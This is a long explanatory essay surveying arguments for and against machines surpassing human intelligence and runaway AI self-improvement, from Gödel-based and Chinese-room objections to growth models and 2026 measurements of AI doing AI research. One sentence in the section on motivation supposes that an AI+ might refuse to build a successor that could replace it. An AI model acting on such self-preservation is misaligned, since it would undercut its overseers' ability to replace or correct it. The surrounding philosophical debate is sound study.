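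The mathematician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any such system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* cannot prove *G*". If *F* is consistent, it can't prove *G*, so *G* is true.

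The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989 and 1994) used the theorem to argue that the human mind is not a computer:

1. A computer that proves theorems works like some formal system *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent, it can't prove its sentence *G*.
3. A human mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. Therefore, no computer is equivalent to a human mathematician.

The standard reply is that the third premise is too strong. The mathematician can see that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, but *F* can usually prove that too. To assert *G* itself, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. This may be easy for a simple system, but the argument requires it for a system that captures all of the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody knows that human reasoning is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a foundation for arithmetic,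 and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Turing made the related point that the theorem limits every particular machine, but nobody has proved that the human intellect has no such limits.

The argument also applies only to computers. Penrose believes that the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build artificial systems that use the same processes. Such a system might not count as "intelligence embedded in silicon", so machines could surpass people without meeting Burkhardt's definition.

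### Searle's Chinese room

In a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters to entries in the rulebook and copies out the shapes it specifies. To the people outside, the answers look like those of a native speaker, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. Searle later put the argument as follows:

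1. Programs manipulate symbols purely by their form.
2. Minds have thoughts, which mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to have a mind.

According to the *systems reply*, the person is only part of a system that understands Chinese as a whole, just as a brain can understand Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook and work outside the room. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders respond that the memorized program might produce a second mind that the person couldn't access. This sounds strange, but the scenario is also strange, because a rulebook for fluent Chinese would probably need billions of entries. Intuitions about someone who follows a short list of rules may not apply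 to someone who has memorized such a rulebook.

*Functionalism*, the main philosophical theory behind the systems reply, defines a mental state by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by injury and causes distress and attempts to escape, so a silicon system with a state in that role would be in pain. Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Functionalists reply that a simulation of addition really does add. They disagree about whether understanding depends on what a thing is made of, as wetness does but addition doesn't.

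Chalmers supports functionalism about the mind with another thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way, so the person's behaviour never changes. If silicon can't support consciousness, the person's consciousness either disappears suddenly when a single neuron is replaced, or fades away while the person sincerely reports that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both very implausible. A critic could accept the second, since Chalmers has shown only that it would be odd.

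According to functionalism, whether a system has a mind depends partly on how it produces its answers, so giving the right ones isn't enough. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next line. Such a machine could pass the Turing test, but it would do no thinking of its own. Nobody could build one, because an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 10¹⁴³¹ possible texts of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the example still shows that intelligence can't be defined simply as intelligent behaviour.

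Turing would have been less interested in this difference. He pointed out that people can't observe each other's thoughts either, but they politely assume that everyone thinks.

Searle's Chinese room argument does not help someone who doubts the singularity, because it assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the answers include a design for a faster chip, the chip will work just as well whether or not anything in the room understands the design.

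### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that machines can't match human performance in the first place. In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, still maintain that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. When the first edition appeared, Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a review named after the book, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. In outline, the argument is:

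1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system.
2. To build a machine with human intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts such a system's behaviour well enough.
3. Mathematics can't provide such a model of a complex system.
4. Therefore, nobody can build a machine with human intelligence.

Complex systems in this sense, such as the weather and the stock market, are more than complicated. Simon (2023), a philosopher at the University of Montreal, lists the book's seven features of such systems in a review of the first edition. These include parts and boundaries that change over time, a supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, and tiny differences that can grow into large ones.

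They are also *non-ergodic*, meaning the average over many cases can differ from what happens to a single case over time. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a coin toss multiplies the gambler's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% per round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss together multiply his money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

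They add that machine learning can guarantee good results only if the cases a system handles later come from the same distribution as its training examples. Human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so success in training doesn't guarantee that a system will work in practice.

That is true, but a system can work without a guarantee. People also learn from the past, and they often get new situations wrong. A process can also be non-ergodic and still be modelled, since a coin and two multipliers describe Peters's gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. If so, some feature other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

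They are more persuasive when they criticize two arguments for machine intelligence. The first relies on the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They point out that the theorem assumes a fixed function and doesn't show that training will find the right network. The second relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which states that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. They object that the principle is unproven and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain.

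This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy a particular brain particle by particle. Simon replies that AI doesn't require such a copy. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, an AI system could have human-level intelligence without predicting what any particular person will do. A simulated hurricane doesn't produce wind, but a system that gives intelligent answers has produced what its users wanted.

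Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, raises two further objections. Landgrebe and Smith appeal to the limits of known mathematics without proving that nobody could discover a better kind. They also demand too much accuracy. A self-driving car, for example, is useful if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even if it isn't as reliable as a mathematical proof.

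Landgrebe and Smith (2024) answered that their argument never required perfection. They think people can't model any complex system well enough, including a parrot that deals with a new situation without trial and error. But Rapaport quotes a passage in which they write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks. They should explain how good a model has to be, especially since people manage with very inexact predictions.

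Simon turns this into a dilemma. Computer models of hurricanes are flawed, but they are among the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes. If using them counts as coping, a machine can cope with flawed models too, and if it doesn't, people can't cope with hurricanes either. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon attacks is flawed, but deny that it is theirs. They attribute human success to an evolved ability that doesn't work by computation. That may be right about people, but it doesn't show that a computer couldn't get the same results another way.

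Their third premise also depends on the level of detail. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) accepts that feedback often makes it impossible to write useful equations for the fine detail of a complex system, but notes that this doesn't rule out equations for its coarser states. A physicist can describe the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and an engineer might likewise reproduce reasoning without tracking every blood vessel in the brain.

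The second premise is the weakest, since neither evolution nor the developers of language models needed such a model. The *Astral Codex Ten* reviewer remarks that people build things they don't understand all the time, and suggests that the complexity of intelligent systems might instead show that nobody can formally guarantee their safety.

Landgrebe and Smith therefore haven't shown that human-level AI is impossible. Smith said in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. That is a very demanding condition, but there have been revolutions in mathematics before.

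### Which objections would stop the singularity?

The table shows what each objection would rule out if it were sound.

| Objection | Would it stop machines from outperforming people? | Would it show that machines lack minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum: some understanding requires a human life | Perhaps in work such as therapy | They would lack some human understanding |
| Weizenbaum: people shouldn't give computers some tasks | No | No |
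| Dreyfus (1972): nobody can write the rules | Only machines that depend on written rules | Only for the same machines |
| Dreyfus (1992): learning like a person requires a similar body and needs | Yes, in work that depends on human judgment, unless engineers supply them | Not by itself |
| Lucas and Penrose: no computer can match human mathematical insight | In some mathematics, and more widely if Penrose is right about understanding | Computers would lack human insight |
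| Searle: manipulating symbols is not understanding | No | Yes, if they only run programs |
| Block: the right answers don't prove intelligence | No | No, but good behaviour wouldn't prove that they have minds |
| Landgrebe and Smith: mathematics can't model complex systems | Yes, in open-ended work | They would lack human intelligence |

Searle's argument could be correct and the singularity could still happen just as soon. Dreyfus's later argument and Landgrebe and Smith's would matter much more if correct, but they are also easier to test, because they imply that machines won't be able to do some kinds of useful work.

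### The argument over language models

Language models have revived the dispute about behaviour and understanding. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are generally intelligent. They judge machines' intelligence the way people judge each other's, by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside the head.

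*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, shows how much of the older debate remains unsettled. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence requires a body by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. A reader, Daniel Story, points out that this changes the standard. Chen and colleagues' commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so the alien might be intelligent without meeting that definition.

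Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires goals of one's own. They compare a language model to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Another reader, Will Conner, replies that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. For the singularity, it matters less where the goals come from than whether the machine can pursue them, since a system could build better chips even if it did so only on instruction.

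The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but not after learning that the shop also sells convincing fakes. Similarly, people know that engineers built language models to produce human-sounding text, so a sentence from a model is weaker evidence of thought than the same sentence from a person. This is a good reason for caution about whether machines have minds, but the analogy works less well for performance. A correct proof is still correct if a machine wrote it, whereas a plastic apple can't do what a real one does.

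Maudlin also appeals to Block's look-up table. He accepts that the table would be too large to build, but thinks language models show that an unintelligent system that gives mostly good answers can be much smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to prove. A system too small to store every answer has to find patterns that let it work out new ones, and the two sides disagree about whether doing this well amounts to intelligence.

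Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT had changed nothing. In their view, it calculates the most likely sequence of symbols and doesn't know anything. They define intelligence as the ability to respond appropriately to a new kind of situation, suddenly and without trial and error. They therefore consider AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, more capable at Go than people but not more intelligent. By the same definition, a machine could discover a cure for cancer by testing millions of molecules without showing intelligence.

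In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that properly designed tests will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long message that a user types is a new sequence, and language models often answer such messages well. They must mean a stronger kind of novelty, such as a problem that nothing in the training material resembles. A fair test would require them to say in advance how different from that material a problem has to be.

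## Would a machine smarter than humans set off runaway self-improvement?

A machine smarter than humans could probably design a still smarter machine. For self-improvement to run away, each generation would also have to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, to keep the process from fading out. Critics give good reasons to doubt that this would continue for many generations, but none of their arguments rules it out, and some of the evidence they cite is compatible with runaway self-improvement.

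### From AI to AI+ to AI++

I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. Since humans designed the first machine, its successor would be more intelligent than it, and could in turn design a still more intelligent one.

Chalmers restates this as three premises:

1. There will be AI, a machine at least as intelligent as the average human.
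2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, so his conclusion could be true even if nothing sudden happened. The premises also hold only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a general lack of interest in it.

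The second premise requires a method of making AI that people can extend. Chalmers notes that sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or train the system further. The AI researcher Toby Walsh is less sure. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he points out that better learning algorithms have come slowly, and that an algorithm's performance on a task often reaches a level that tuning can't raise. He credits deep learning's successes mostly to bigger data sets and networks. But enlarging these is also a way of extending a method, and it worked for years.

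The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Whether the argument succeeds depends on which of these is closer to the truth. Yet none of the 27 commentators in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* special issue on Chalmers's paper focused on the thesis.

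### Does intelligence bring the ability to design intelligence?

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad makes two objections to Chalmers's example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that large returns would continue through many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections seem right, and the example is the only specific evidence Chalmers offers for the thesis.

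Chalmers's argument doesn't require general intelligence, however. It requires only an ability that lets a system build successors with more of that ability, and Chalmers suggests programming. An explosion in programming ability would matter beyond programming only if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, improved too. But a superb programmer that was bad at science might still be able to write a program that was good at it.

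Walsh thinks the argument confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. For example, speech recognizers built with deep learning are excellent, but none has ever improved deep learning itself. People can likewise learn chess or French, but nobody has found a quick way to become better at learning in general, and average performance on IQ tests rose only slowly over the past century.

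This was a fair description of the AI systems of 2016. It applies less well to the machine in Good's argument, which surpasses humans at all intellectual work, including research on learning algorithms. The comparison with people also overlooks that an AI could use gains in productivity to enlarge or speed up its own mind. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but none of them let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Even so, an AI that can edit its own mind may not know what to change, especially if that mind is an opaque neural network.

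Walsh also asks why the runaway should begin at the human level, which is just one point on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Chalmers agrees that a self-improving system could in principle start below that level. The human level still matters because humans now do the design work. Once machines can do that work as well and more cheaply, the number of designers no longer depends on how many people go into AI research.

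### How fast the loop would run

A simple equation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let *I* be the intelligence of the best machine, and suppose that machines do all the work of improving it:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*a*

Here *c* sets the initial pace, and *a* determines how much a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. The table uses a starting value of *I* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 per year.

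| Value of *a* | Effect of doubling *I* on the pace | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4 times as fast | 1.11 | 2 | Infinite | No value |

If each machine is more intelligent than its designer by a fixed ratio, and each takes equally long to design its successor, growth is exponential and *a* is 1. If a machine with twice the intelligence also designs its successor in half the time, *a* is 2. This is why Solomonoff's series of ever-quicker doublings ends after four years.

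Chalmers combines the two effects in one example, in which each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. In principle, both speed and intelligence become infinite within four years. But most of the gain before then is in speed. After ten generations, with a day and a half left, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast and only 2.6 times as intelligent.

In Bostrom's version of the equation, which Thorstad examines in detail, the rate of improvement equals the design effort going into the machines, weighted by its quality, divided by the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. If this weighted effort grows in proportion to *I*, then *a* is 1 when further improvements stay equally hard, less than 1 when they get harder, and more than 1 when they get easier.

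Critics don't all reject the same rate of growth. Walsh defines the singularity by exponential growth and doubts that even this will happen. Thorstad says that most authors have faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. If it doubled every two years instead, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. That would still be one of the largest changes in history, though hardly an explosion in Bostrom's sense.

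No such law would hold forever, so the outcome also depends on how far up the scale of intelligence it applies. With *a* = 2 in the table's example, intelligence triples in less than seven years. If the law failed at that point, the machines would be impressive, but there would be no runaway self-improvement.

The equation assumes a scale for measuring intelligence. Walsh observes that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one, and Chalmers concedes that rescaling can make his argument fail. One way around this problem is to let *I* stand for the amount of useful AI research the machines do in a year. The number then has a practical meaning, although it is still hard to measure.

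### Faster minds and smarter minds

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who helped propose the universal measure of intelligence, agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but asks what exactly would explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world and compares what its members would experience with what humans outside would see.

Suppose computers become faster, and the extra power speeds up simulated minds and their virtual world equally. The minds notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. Humans outside can record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but eventually they can't keep up. The activity might then look to them like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. This is a *speed explosion*, but neither group has observed an intelligence explosion.

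If the extra computing power instead creates more minds, no single mind becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, just as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter doubts that this continues indefinitely as the society grows. He finds an intelligence explosion implausible without extra computing power, even with better algorithms.

The difference between faster minds and smarter ones matters less to people outside if the minds are doing research. A thousand years of work by fast but ordinary scientists would change the world, provided the work depended mainly on thinking. For a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human's, a chemical reaction seems to take a thousand times longer. Hutter argues more generally that speeding up a mind without speeding up its surroundings gives it more time to reflect on each observation, but there may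 be a limit to what it can learn from so little information.

Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a ceiling. Noughts and crosses has one, since nobody can play better than a perfect strategy. On the universal measure, every agent scores between 0 and 1, and the maximum belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer can run. Machines could keep approaching that maximum without an intelligence explosion. Replacing each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*) would make the same progress look explosive, because 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would become 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for a game like chess, but he adds that tiny differences near the top might decide which agent wins, as split seconds do in a race.

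A ceiling on intelligence would prevent superintelligence only if it were just above the human level. Walsh suggests that intelligence might have a natural limit like Dunbar's number, the apparent limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups. He admits that nothing suggests humans are close to such a limit, but says there is equally little reason to think it is far above them. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the limit. The brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on food, constraints that a data centre doesn't have.

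### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are made, and that replacing human researchers with machines won't remove this difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Developed countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In chip research, productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent so much more on it.

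Other critics make similar claims about science as a whole. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. On this view, a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves call the underlying problem the "complexity brake". In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), a reply to Kurzweil's timetable, they argue that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge and complicated theories they need.

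The complexity brake is mainly an objection to the first premise. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen argued that human-level software requires a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch, and he expected none of these by 2045. Language models have since become very capable without a detailed theory of the brain, so the brake doesn't apply to AI research in the way Allen and Greaves expected. It could still apply to the knowledge required for later rounds of improvement.

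Thorstad's figures show that ideas get harder to find, but not that a runaway is impossible. In a runaway, research effort also grows, because the machines supply it. Economists who study this measure how many times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, and call this ratio *r*. If *r* is greater than 1 and the technology does its own research, growth accelerates, as it does in the table when *a* is greater than 1.

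For chips, *r* was well above 1. If the density of components doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, so *r* was about 5. If the chips had been doing the research, and had become better researchers in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity.

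Another of Thorstad's arguments casts doubt on the second of those conditions. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponential growth in computing power led to only linear gains in performance. If research ability also grows this slowly, 21 doublings of hardware improve it by only 21 equal steps, and the loop probably fades out.

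This objection is better than the one about the pond, but it depends on the choice of scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much. When Elo rises steadily, the odds in favor of new programs over a given older one therefore keep multiplying. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest a better measure, and the obvious candidate is how much research a system gets done.

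*rebooting the singularity*, a post about a reply to Thorstad written jointly with Tom Davidson of Forethought, relies partly on estimates of *r* for software. Readers of the draft found mistakes in the estimate for linear programming, a standard method of optimization. The lower end of its 90% range should have been 0.82, not 0.082, and the upper end was 2.42. That range includes both a loop that slows down and one that accelerates, so even for a well-studied kind of software, the data don't show which would happen.

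In the same discussion, a critic questioned whether copying an AI researcher is as good as hiring more people. The post's example was Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain, while a company that keeps hiring has to take increasingly weak candidates. The critic accepted that a few Avas would be very useful, but thought a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots. Science has often advanced through fierce disagreement. Engineers might reduce this problem by training the copies differently, but it is a good reason not to count a million copies as a million different researchers.

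### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky uses the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to explain the issue. The outcome depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until *k* passed 1. At a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The team stopped the reaction after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings.

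Such a small excess was safe only because some of the neutrons came out late. Had *k* been 1.0006 without the late ones, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-improvement could have a similar division between quick returns, from better software or rented computers, and slow ones, from new chip factories. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes:

- **Fizzle.** Returns are so poor that the loop dies out. Suppose a machine that puts in *w* units of work gets log(*w*) units back. With natural logarithms, a million units of work yield about 14, and reinvesting those 14 makes almost no difference.
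- **Combustion.** AI gradually takes over more of the world's work, and growth speeds up over years. No single system matters much compared with the rest of the economy.
- **Explosion.** One system finds enough quick improvements to become far more intelligent before it needs new factories, and then designs much better technology.

Yudkowsky favours the intelligence explosion hypothesis, partly because of human evolution. Evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to find. He calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It covers only natural selection on brains up to the human level, and returns on improvements to intelligence could still fall above that level or in a different kind of system.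 But it is evidence against the claim that such improvements always become drastically harder.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. In Thorstad's example, if nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. AI research has many parts that could limit its speed in this way, including mining and building power stations and chip factories. Nobody expects all of these to become thousands of times faster overnight.

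Bottlenecks make Bostrom's fastest scenarios, which take hours or days, hard to believe, but they are less of an obstacle to slower ones. Research that became ten times as fast would fit a century of progress into a decade, and researchers with that much extra capacity would presumably work on the bottlenecks. Software could also become more efficient without new factories, although this might require large experiments on existing computers.

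Thorstad adds that growth eventually meets physical limits. The smallest parts of modern transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers force too much energy through them. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of energy or another resource, but he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+.

Thorstad also objects more generally that a sustained explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. Supporters can reply that growth has sped up enormously before. Hutter reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once people farmed, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. By analogy, Hanson thinks machine intelligence could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. Two earlier jumps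 are a very small sample, and the prehistoric figures are partly guesswork, but these estimates make it harder to treat present growth rates as normal.

### Problems that grow too fast

Some problems become so much harder as they get larger that faster computers barely help. Walsh argues that even exponential improvement would not overcome this difficulty, and that no amount of improvement would let a machine solve problems that are provably unsolvable by computers.

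The technologist Ramez Naam applied this idea to the design of minds, in an argument that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes and criticizes. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The square root of 2 is about 1.4, which is 70% of 2.

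This calculation assumes the team can build only its equal, although in the example it built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. If the calculation starts from that achievement instead, the AI could design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, or 2.8 on the team's scale. The next would reach 3.4, the one after that 3.7, and the series would level off at 4. In a follow-up, Naam also found that almost every assumption about rising difficulty produced a curve that levelled off.

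So self-improvement does level off in this model, but only at four times the combined intelligence of a team of experts. The model also gives every generation the same computing power, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that a powerful system could get more. If each generation could do twice as much computation, the ceiling would be eight times the team's intelligence.

The essay also questions whether hard problems limit intelligence in practice. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, quickly becomes intractable in the worst case. Yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Perfect play in chess and Go is also intractable, but programs only had to play better than people. Similarly, a machine wouldn't need to find the best possible design for its successor. Walsh accepts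 that AI usually relies on such shortcuts, but replies that they have limits too, so some problems will remain too hard for any machine. Some surely will, but nobody has shown that designing a more intelligent machine is one of them.

### Would anyone keep it going?

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. He once discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent it, because another country might then build it first. An AI+ might also refuse to create a successor if it is intelligent enough to see that the successor could replace it or have different goals.

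One AI+ that strongly wanted to build better machines might be enough to start the process, but other AI+ systems could stop it if they came first. Hutter agrees that unwillingness is the most likely obstacle, but he doesn't think it very likely, because governments and companies find it hard to resist useful technology.

### Weaker versions of the claim

Some recent defenders claim less than Good did. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a strong hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak one is much easier to support but almost as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* finds the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' abilities in ways that matter for safety.

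Thorstad's arguments do little to undermine these weaker claims. He disputes growth through many orders of magnitude, but says that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Walsh is also less dismissive than his title suggests. In 2016, he expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, though he thought that people might have to do much of the programming themselves.

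AI researchers are divided. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if machines did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Just over half of respondents gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third thought it likely. The argument starts from machines already doing nearly all the research, so these answers are not predictions of when the acceleration would happen.

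### AI doing AI research in 2026

The debate used to rely on analogies with drugs, chips and neutrons, but AI companies can now measure part of the self-improvement loop directly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the figure needs independent checking.

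The same month, Anthropic published a system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) that found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and Claude does that work instantly. The other 74% takes as long as before, so research becomes only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly or make people much faster at the work they still do.

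Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, concluded that feedback from AI into AI research was not yet self-sustaining. In Yudkowsky's terms, *k* was still below 1. Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month, he judged that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks.

This evidence counts against the claim that a runaway had already begun by September 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one will begin later. Fermi's neutron count levelled off every time until the last few inches of the rod came out, and in the growth table the three curves are almost identical after the first year. A better test would compare total research effort, human and machine, with the resulting progress over several years. If progress kept accelerating while human effort and spending on computers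 stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of a runaway.

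## Have machines surpassed human intelligence by now?

Machines have surpassed people at some intellectual work, but not across all human abilities. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that experts could not, and could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person two working days. They were much less dependable on long tasks than on short ones, and robots had not shown comparable ability at housework. Most technology leaders who have announced that the singularity has begun mean that change has sped up, which could be true even if machines still lag behind people in many ways.

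### Can anyone rank minds on one scale?

Burkhardt's definition makes sense only if people and machines can be ranked by intelligence. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, denies that they can. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence consists of many abilities, each with its own scale. He points out that no known measurement ranks animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet people outdo squirrels at most other mental tasks.

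Averaging abilities doesn't settle whether machines have surpassed human intelligence, because the result depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose a specialist scores 90 out of 100 in mathematics and 20 in physical care, such as washing and feeding a patient, while an all-rounder scores 60 in both. The all-rounder has the higher average if both abilities count equally, but the specialist does if mathematics counts three times as much as physical care.

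| Weight of mathematics | Weight of physical care | Specialist's average | All-rounder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 76 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 48 | 60 |

The order changes when the weight of mathematics falls below 4/7 (about 0.57), even though neither agent has become better or worse. No experiment could show which weights are right, because they depend on what someone wants the agents to do.

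The universal measure of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoids choosing the weights by hand. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe. An environment is anything in which the agent acts and receives rewards, such as a game or a job. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count the most. The idea is that an agent that doesn't know where it is should treat simpler possibilities as more likely.

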